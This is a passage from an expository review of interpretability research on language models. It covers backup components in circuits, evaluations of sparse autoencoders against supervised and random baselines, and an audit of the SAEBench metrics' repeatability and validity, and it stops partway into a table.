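Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair is usually a counterweight of this kind. If a component switches on only when another fails, its contribution should stay level as the other's signal gradually weakens, and then jump. A counterweight's contribution should change steadily. They varied the signal in four models, and a straight line with a clear slope described the response of 68 of 81 components. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The lines also predicted the responses to intermediate signals fairly well. However,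 they had selected components that write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same straight-line response, and all seven were counterweights.

Opposition between parts seems to be common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse some of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this tendency can't explain the results for the name movers.

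Both kinds of compensation may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one after another, ten heads involved in retrieving earlier text. Backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so. Some mechanisms may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then repeated the search on what was left. It found almost nothing that could do the job, though the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many parts.

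### Testing SAE latents against labelled ones

Attention heads are parts of the architecture, but an SAE's latents are learned, so it has to be tested whether they divide the activations in a way the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this on the indirect object task because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what information the model needs for it. Three attributes describe each sentence: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

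As a benchmark, they first built a supervised dictionary, a set of directions calculated from the labels, each representing one value of one attribute, such as "the indirect object is Mary". If an SAE does badly on a test, the SAE may be poor, or it may be impossible to split the activations in that way. A supervised dictionary that passes the same test rules out the second explanation. They then used four properties to compare the supervised dictionary with SAEs trained on sentences from the task and SAEs trained on general web text.

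To test sufficiency, they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked whether the model could still do the task. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction, kept whatever the dictionary had failed to capture, and compared the damage with that from replacing the whole activation with its average. Suppose the average lowers the logit difference by 3 and removing the reconstruction lowers it by only 1.5. The part that the dictionary missed must then still contain useful information. A dictionary can pass the first test and fail the second, just as either part of the max network is sufficient but not necessary. Neither test shows whether any single latent is meaningful, since both treat the reconstruction as a whole.

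The control test checks whether changing a few latents can change a single attribute. Makelov and colleagues took two sentences that differed in only one attribute, such as the indirect object. They subtracted some of the latents active on the first sentence, added some of those active on the second, and measured whether the output changed as much as when they swapped the entire activation. They limited how many latents they could change, because replacing everything would turn any activation into any other. The choice of latents could differ from sentence to sentence and didn't depend on any interpretation of them, so an SAE could pass even if it had divided up the information in an unexpected way.

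To interpret each latent, they found the description with the highest F1 score and checked whether the latent's effect on the model matched that description.

The supervised dictionary did well on all of these tests. Both kinds of SAE found latents interpretable in terms of the task, but neither gave as much control as the supervised dictionary. Editing an attribute took fewer changes with SAEs trained on the task than with those trained on web text. So a latent can track the right concept and have a readable description without being a good way to control what the model does with that concept.

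Makelov and colleagues describe two problems that may help explain the difference. In what they call occlusion, an SAE represents the stronger of two attributes and misses the other, even if the second is only slightly weaker and the model needs both. Ablating latents one at a time would never show that the missing attribute matters, because no latent represents it. In over-splitting, an SAE spreads an attribute with just two values, such as which name comes first, over many latents with no clear meaning. Both problems also appeared in toy models, which suggests that they aren't specific to this task. The comparison still favours the supervised dictionary somewhat, because its builders knew which attributes they would later try to edit.

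### Would another search find the same circuit?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Researchers now often use automated methods, which estimate the importance of every connection in a model, average the estimates over a set of prompts, and keep the connections that score highest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the results depend on the prompts and settings. They tested the methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks: identifying indirect objects, matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, and predicting a year later than a given one.

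To test the effect of the data, they drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. They also paraphrased prompts and varied the replacement values and the methods of averaging and estimation. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

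Méloux and colleagues found instability at every stage. The exact effect of a connection varied widely from prompt to prompt, even among prompts of the same kind. Small changes in the data or settings led to very different circuits. When they varied several settings at once for the task about years, no method was consistently more stable than the others.

Fast estimates add errors of their own, and gradient-based ones are particularly misleading about parts that have backups. Calculating every effect exactly takes too long for large models, so most automated methods multiply the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes. In the max network with a = 5 and b = 3, the output at first falls one for one as a falls, so this method predicts that removing a will lower the output by 5. The output actually falls by 2, because b sets the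 output once a drops below 3.

An average can be reliable even when the effect varies between prompts. If removing a connection worsens the result by 2 on half of all prompts and by 0 on the rest, the average effect is 1, and 100 prompts are enough to estimate it to within about 0.1. But when many connections have averages near the cutoff, a small error decides which ones enter the circuit, much as a change of wording could push a latent out of the top k in a TopK SAE.

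Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how much the circuit changes. But low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the circuits are wrong. In the max network, one search might return a and another b. The two circuits would have a Jaccard index of 0, yet each would reproduce the output perfectly. One would have to remove both at once to find out that they are alternatives.

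## Random baselines: scores without learned features

Joshi and colleagues showed that an encoder can get good disentanglement scores even if it outputs random numbers. Two groups have run comparable tests on SAEs for language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) used ordinary transformers but kept some of the SAE's own weights at or near their random starting values. Both groups got scores close to those of ordinary SAEs. The second result is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because the closest matches came mostly from a baseline that could still learn a good deal.

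### What a null baseline tests

A null baseline is a comparison system that lacks the property a measure is supposed to detect, or has only a restricted version of it. If the baseline scores as well as the real system, a high score is not evidence of that property.

Suppose we think there is an even chance that an SAE has found meaningful features, and that 95% of SAEs with meaningful features score above 0.8 on some measure. If only 5% of SAEs without meaningful features score that high, a high score raises the probability from 50% to 95%. If 80% of them score that high, it raises the probability only to 54%. Without a null baseline, we don't know which case applies.

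The meaning of a tie depends on what the researchers removed. If an SAE trained on a transformer with random weights scores as well as one trained on an ordinary transformer, the score can't show that latents reflect something the transformer learned, because the random transformer has learned nothing. A trained transformer presumably does have features, so if an SAE with frozen weights scores well on it, the score can't show that the SAE found the right directions. Baselines can also be badly chosen. Almost any SAE will beat pure noise, and a tie is weak evidence if the baseline can still learn most of what matters.

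### Autointerpretability

In the original autointerpretability score, a language model predicts how strongly a latent fires on each token. Scoring a whole SAE this way takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then showed another language model 40 short passages on which it fired, with the relevant tokens marked, and had that model write a description.

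To score the description, a language model uses it to classify new examples. In what Paulo and colleagues call detection, the model decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. A description that names the right token but misses the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

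Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 passages, then classified 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

Overly broad descriptions can score well on this test. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of passages, and its description fits all of those and 10% of the rest. If half of the 100 test passages activate the latent, using the description to classify them would give 95 correct answers on average. But in ordinary text, only about 1% of the passages that fit the description would activate the latent.

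### Sparse probing and RAVEL

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a labelled concept, such as a language or a person's profession. Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's average activation on examples with and without the concept, pick the k latents with the largest difference, and train a linear classifier on them. The score is the classifier's accuracy. With k = 1, a high score means a single latent tracks the concept well.

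A single coordinate of the residual stream is a more useful baseline than random guessing, which scores 0.5. When Karvonen and colleagues picked one instead of a latent, it scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. An SAE that scores 0.70 is therefore only slightly better than using the residual stream directly.

*RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether interpretability methods can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others, and first applied it to five families of methods on Llama2-7B. In the version for SAEs, researchers might try to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French. They run the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and train a binary mask that selects which latents take their values from "Tokyo". They then decode the edited latents, put the result back into the model, and check its answers. The cause score measures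 how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. The RAVEL score averages the two.

Averaging the cause and isolation scores can give 0.5 both to an edit that does nothing and to one that turns Paris into Tokyo entirely. The first would score 0 for cause and, if the model had answered the original questions correctly, 1 for isolation. The second would score 1 for cause and, where the two cities' attributes differ, 0 for isolation. As with sparse probing, the informative part of the scale therefore starts well above zero.

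### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs trained on five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
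| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the trained vectors for input and output tokens stay |
| Control | The input vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

The control uses the trained model's weights but removes the information about which tokens are in the input, so the latents should be impossible to describe. Most experiments used TopK SAEs with 64 times as many latents as the model has dimensions and 32 latents active at a time, trained on 100 million tokens of text. For each SAE, 100 random latents were scored, mainly by fuzzing, and the results were reported as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so chance is 0.5.

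In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap in the smallest models fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that autointerpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures, was also broadly similar for trained and random versions. Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text, and the overall pattern did not change.

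Autointerpretability scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and with four latents active at a time, explained much less variance than the standard SAEs but had similar autointerpretability scores.

Researchers often check how much worse a model predicts text when they replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This measure is uninformative for a random transformer, which predicts text very badly with either set of activations. For the same reason, a random transformer can't serve as a baseline for ablation. It can't serve as one for RAVEL either, because it has no knowledge of Paris to edit. The results of Heap and colleagues therefore bear on whether latents have good descriptions and reconstruct activations well, but not on whether a model uses them.

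### Latents for single tokens

The latents differed more between the trained and randomly weighted models than their scores did. In the randomly weighted models, many latents fired on one token wherever it appeared. One fired on "trainers", whether the word meant shoes or people. Another fired on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". A third fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

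Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens, calculated from each token's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as would be expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way.

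High entropy isn't good in itself, because it was also high throughout the control, where latents had nothing consistent to respond to. Entropy and the autointerpretability score are more informative together. In the random models, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained models also had such latents with accurate descriptions. The average autointerpretability score did not show this difference, because a latent for a single token is easy to describe and raises the average as much as one for an abstract concept.

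This limits what the experiment shows about any particular latent. A latent for "trainers" could easily come from a random transformer, so its autointerpretability score is almost no evidence of what the model learned. A latent that fires on many different words for the same idea, and only on those, would be much harder to attribute to a random transformer.

### Why random transformers have sparse structure

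Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Text is already sparse, since any particular word appears only rarely, and random layers may preserve this. Suppose that the activations are x = Dz, where z lists which features are present, mostly zeros, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

After multiplication by W, the features have new directions, WD, but the same sparse list z still describes the data. We can therefore use an SAE to look for the same structure as before. Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, but Heap and colleagues found in a small example that the structure appeared to remain after these too.

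Alternatively, random layers may make data look sparser than it was. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network and measured how well SAEs could reconstruct the inputs and outputs at each level of sparsity. SAEs reconstructed sparse inputs much better than Gaussian noise, but the difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that the random network had created some sparse structure. With word vectors, SAEs reconstructed the outputs better than the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

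The control had the trained model's layers but no fixed vector for each token, and its latents were nearly impossible to describe. The random models with good scores all had a fixed vector for each token. This difference is consistent with the first explanation and with the many latents for single tokens.

If so, the problem may be less serious for data in which meaningful concepts don't correspond to single tokens. Heap and colleagues point to an earlier chess experiment, also led by Karvonen, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) is a useful concept, but no single token marks it.

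Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained transformers. An early version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The ICLR 2026 version has a title about the metrics instead, and in it they recommend treating those metrics as useful but insufficient.

### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by summing about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. Besides TopK, they used BatchTopK, which keeps an average of 20 latents per sample over a whole batch; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka,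 which learns features at several levels of detail. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, even when TopK can find the right ones.

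In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages make recovery look worse than it is, because a feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The median feature appears in only about one of every 2,200 samples. An SAE that recovers only the common features therefore captures much of the activity in the data, but it misses the rare features, including any dangerous ones.

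Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder, because their artificial features occurred independently. That is plausible, but their test was harder than a real model in another way, because the artificial features interfered with each other much more. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in the test's 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The ranking of the SAEs was the same on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 100 latents active, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other SAEs.

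### Freezing parts of an SAE

For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents respectively. Alongside each ordinary SAE they trained three baselines:

| Baseline | What stays random | What the SAE can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The decoder directions | The encoder, which determines when each latent fires |
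| Frozen encoder | The encoder directions | The threshold at which each latent fires, and the decoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, and the decoder within that limit |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in autointerpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three of these scores. The results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active and averaged over three seeds, show where the numbers for probing and RAVEL come from:

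| | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one latent) | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder, the loosest of the three baselines, scored 0.73 on RAVEL and had a high average autointerpretability score of 0.88. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on RAVEL. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on autointerpretability, so autointerpretability does distinguish ordinary SAEs from at least one strict baseline.

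The frozen decoder also did worse in other settings. For JumpReLU SAEs, its explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained version. When Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of active latents in BatchTopK SAEs, the frozen decoder's RAVEL score stayed between 0.57 and 0.62, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 with 160 or more latents active. If an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder improved on that score by only a third to a half as much as the trained SAE did.

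Even the frozen decoder contains some information about the data. For the results above, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions in which activations vary most were more likely to appear. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines, with 30 comparisons for each score across the three layers. They were in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons don't establish that the baselines are as good. "Match" seems too strong for these results, though many of the gaps are small.

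### Why random directions do well at probing

The strict baselines came closest to the fully trained SAE on sparse probing. At one setting, with 225 latents active, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of latents, since among tens of thousands some will correlate with a concept by chance.

Statistical chance can't explain much of the 0.69 score. By the earlier calculation, the best of 73,728 unrelated latents would have a correlation of only about 0.15 with the concept over 1,000 examples. If half the examples have the concept, that corresponds to an accuracy of at most 0.58, which would fall back to 0.5 on new examples. A score of 0.69 therefore requires latents that carry information about the concept.

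That information more likely comes from the language model, whose activations already contain information about professions and languages. Any direction that overlaps with the relevant ones will pick up some of it. Single coordinates of the residual stream scored 0.65 at this layer without any SAE, and the frozen encoder, whose latents fire according to random directions, scored 0.64. A frozen decoder has a further advantage because its encoder can still learn when to fire, and the probe doesn't use the decoder directions. Sparse probing is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's decoder directions are right, even when it correctly identifies a latent that tracks a concept.

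The differences were somewhat larger elsewhere. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, fully trained JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.81 and the best baseline 0.74.

RAVEL had the opposite problem at the other two layers, where the test seems to have barely worked for any of the SAEs. The fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 at layer 19 and 0.53 on Llama-3-8B, while most baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. All these scores are near the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get, so they can't show that the baselines were as good as the trained SAEs. Only the results at layer 12 provide much evidence about editing.

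### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds like a tight limit, but it corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction w, and a feature has a direction f perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

d = 0.8w + 0.6f

This new direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, and now has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The main "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues found in an ordinary SAE had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 with the probe for that concept, so a soft-frozen latent can get about as close to a feature as some latents that researchers treat as good detectors.

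Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen latent can reach an arbitrary feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. But they count a feature as reachable only if a latent could align with it perfectly. The limit is far less restrictive for partial alignment, which may be enough to edit an attribute.

Their results with tighter limits fit this reading. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.80 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. At 0.95, a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Fixing the directions completely, with the same kind of random start, lowered explained variance to 0.43 and the RAVEL score to 0.56, so even a small amount of freedom made a large difference to both. Sparse probing scores showed no such pattern, at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.67 for the three settings.

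Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random start. In one JumpReLU run, most decoder directions had barely moved after 5% of training, yet explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. This is a good reason to test a soft-frozen baseline. But they tracked the directions only through the first 10% of training, so the result doesn't show where an ordinary SAE's directions end up or whether later movement makes individual latents meaningful.

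### A criticism of evaluation

In an earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they say instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The revised text calls the findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". No detailed reply to the paper seems to have been published so far.

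A baseline that scores well without good features shows that the score can be misleading, but it doesn't show that SAEs with slightly higher scores lack good features. An ordinary SAE and a frozen one could have similar average scores for different reasons, as the trained and random transformers did in Heap and colleagues' experiments.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings and with several seeds where possible. They also advise looking at the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each score separately, instead of giving the SAE a single pass or fail. In their experiments, freezing the decoder lowered an SAE's explained variance much more than its sparse probing score. Small gaps need particular care because recalculating a score on the same SAE can also change it.

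## An audit of SAEBench: are the scores repeatable and valid?

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) has become the standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its eight measures include sparse probing, RAVEL and an autointerpretability score. Many new SAE designs are small changes to old ones, so researchers need to know how much the scores vary by chance and whether a higher score means a better SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six of the scores and advises against using two of them. David Chanin also co-authored SAEBench and led the earlier work on absorption.

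### SCR and TPP, step by step

The two scores that did worst are ones Karvonen and colleagues designed for SAEBench. They wanted a stricter test than RAVEL, where an edit can change a model's answer by altering a few important latents even if the SAE has spread the concept over many more. Setting latents to zero removes the concept completely only if researchers have found all the latents that represent it.

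Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether removing a few latents can correct a biased classifier. Suppose the classifier should tell doctors from nurses:

1. Train a linear probe on biographies in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The probe can then do well by detecting either profession or gender.
2. Find the N latents whose average activation differs most between men and women.
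3. Set those latents to zero and run the probe on what remains.
4. Measure its accuracy on new biographies in which profession and gender are unrelated.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation restores:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If the biased probe gets 60% right, an unbiased probe gets 95%, and the ablation raises the biased probe's accuracy to 74%, SCR is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.40.

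Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether different concepts have different latents. Researchers train one probe for each of four professions. For each profession, they find the N latents whose removal most damages its probe, set them to zero, and measure the drop in each probe's accuracy. If removing the "doctor" latents lowers the doctor probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other three by an average of 4, the difference is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. The TPP score is the average of these differences over the four professions.

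Both scores rely on ablation, but neither shows whether the language model uses a latent. They measure the accuracy of separate probes, without running the language model after the ablation. They therefore take little compute, but they only test how the SAE divides the information in the activations.

The number of latents removed, N, ranges from 2 to 500. Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results for N = 20, while Chanin treats N = 10 as standard.

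### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin first calculated each score five times, with different seeds, for a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The SAE stayed the same, so any variation came from the measurement. The table includes sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that SAEBench's maintainers added after the original release. It uses 113 labelled data sets instead of 5 and chooses the strength of the probe's sparsity penalty by cross-validation.

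| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
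| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column is for a researcher who scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the difference is real. If a score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ, because both runs contribute noise. If σ were known exactly, a difference larger than 1.96 × √2 σ, or about 2.8σ, would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. This raises the threshold to about 3.9 standard deviations.

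For TPP with 50 latents, the threshold is 0.083, almost as large as the score itself, so a second SAE would have to score nearly twice as high for a single run of each to show that it was better. For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is slightly larger than the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found between ordinary SAEs and ones with frozen decoders. They averaged over three seeds, which lowers the threshold, but the same gap between two single runs would be weak evidence of a real difference.

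RAVEL's score had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across runs, partly because it averages two scores whose errors must almost cancel. These are the cause and isolation scores, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. In runs where edits changed the intended attribute more often, they must therefore also have disturbed other attributes more often. Anyone who reports the cause score alone needs a difference of 0.075 to distinguish it from run-to-run noise.

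These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. SCR with 500 latents varied by 27% on an SAE for GPT-2 small and by less than 3% on one for Llama-3.1-8B. But across all four SAEs that Chanin tested, probing and autointerpretability scores generally varied much less than most SCR and TPP scores.

Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench score to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the seed achieves this, because everyone who uses the same seed should get the same number, but it hides any variation between seeds.

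### Following the scores through training

Chanin next trained four quite different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points during training. Most scores rose as training went on, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, in one case by 0.065 per billion tokens of training, so someone relying on SCR would have concluded that the SAE was getting worse.

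The falling scores are a strong warning about the measure, but we would need known features to show that it is at fault. The decline could be real, because absorption could make an SAE worse at isolating concepts even as its reconstruction improves. However, sparse probing and RAVEL scores improved over the same period, and it is hard to believe that an SAE separates concepts best when it has barely begun to learn.

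A useful score should also vary more between SAEs than it fluctuates between checkpoints. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs by this fluctuation. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent, and 1.8 for autointerpretability. SCR with 10 latents did fairly well, with a ratio of at least 3.5, which means that it ranked the SAEs consistently, though the ranking could still be wrong.

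A harder test used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step sampled. Chanin trained each version with three seeds and split the variance in every score into differences between versions, between training seeds, and between checkpoints of the same run. For sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. For SCR with 10 latents, the figures were 9% and 45%. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores. Four of these were basic statistics such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes.

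On nine of the 34 scores, including sparse probing with one latent and both SCR and TPP with 10 latents, the best version was different for each of the three training seeds. If the best of the four versions were random for each seed, all three would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 37.5%, so we would expect about 13 such scores. The nine observed are consistent with many of the scores containing no information about which version was better.

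The four versions may be almost equally good, leaving little difference to find. But they did differ in some respects, because reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for every seed. Reconstruction error was always best for the version that sampled one size, while the sae-probes score with five latents was always best for the version that sampled two, so repeatable scores can still disagree with each other. Across the informative scores, the average rank correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

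### Checking against known features

Chanin tested whether the scores reflect quality using SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a random direction, and each activation vector is the sum of the active features, scaled by varying strengths. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is active and its siblings are not. A few features are active often, but most are rarely active. The artificial data therefore imitates some of the properties that make text difficult, such as the hierarchies that cause absorption.

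The test included 35 trained SAEs of five designs and seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, so it could cover at most a quarter of the features, presumably the most common ones. Chanin measured how well an SAE recovered the true directions by matching its decoder directions one to one with true features and averaging the cosine similarities. Chanin also used F1 to check whether latents fired at the right times. The test also included a perfect SAE, built by hand from the 4,096 most common true directions and their exact activations.

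Versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR are easy to construct for such data. A probe might have to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, for example, and SCR might have to remove the influence of one feature on a probe for another. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the recovery of true directions, with sparse probing at 1, 4 and 16 latents and the other two scores at 10, 100 and 500:

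| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At 500 latents, SCR scores tended to be higher for SAEs that had recovered the true directions less well. At the standard setting of 10 latents, the correlation between score and recovery was positive, but the perfect SAE still ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

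The fixed number of ablations may explain part of this. A perfect SAE represents the unwanted feature with only one or two latents, so when researchers remove ten, at least eight removals are unnecessary and could destroy information that the probe uses. If an SAE spreads the feature over ten latents, all ten removals could help. Removing 500 latents would presumably do much more unintended damage.

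TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to direction recovery and correlated at −0.69 with the F1 measure. Its correlation with direction recovery rose to +0.42 when the test used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, although a valid score should have been uninformative there. TPP therefore seems to respond to something other than how well an SAE has captured the features.

Sparse probing did better, but it didn't distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On real text, one-latent probing scores are well below 100%, so this ceiling may matter less in practice.

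The case against SCR is weaker with 10 latents than with more, because its correlation of 0.65 is close to that of sparse probing with one latent. Chanin argues that SCR with 10 latents is still too fragile, because the correlation was +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10 on three variations of the artificial data. But each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. With five, a rank correlation of at least 0.90 would occur by chance one time in 24, so the real differences between the variations could easily be smaller than they look.

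### A shuffled decoder

Another experiment shows why repeatability is not enough. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but contributed another latent's direction to the reconstruction. A second altered SAE had random weights and the same number of active latents as the original. The scores below are averages over three runs:

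| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
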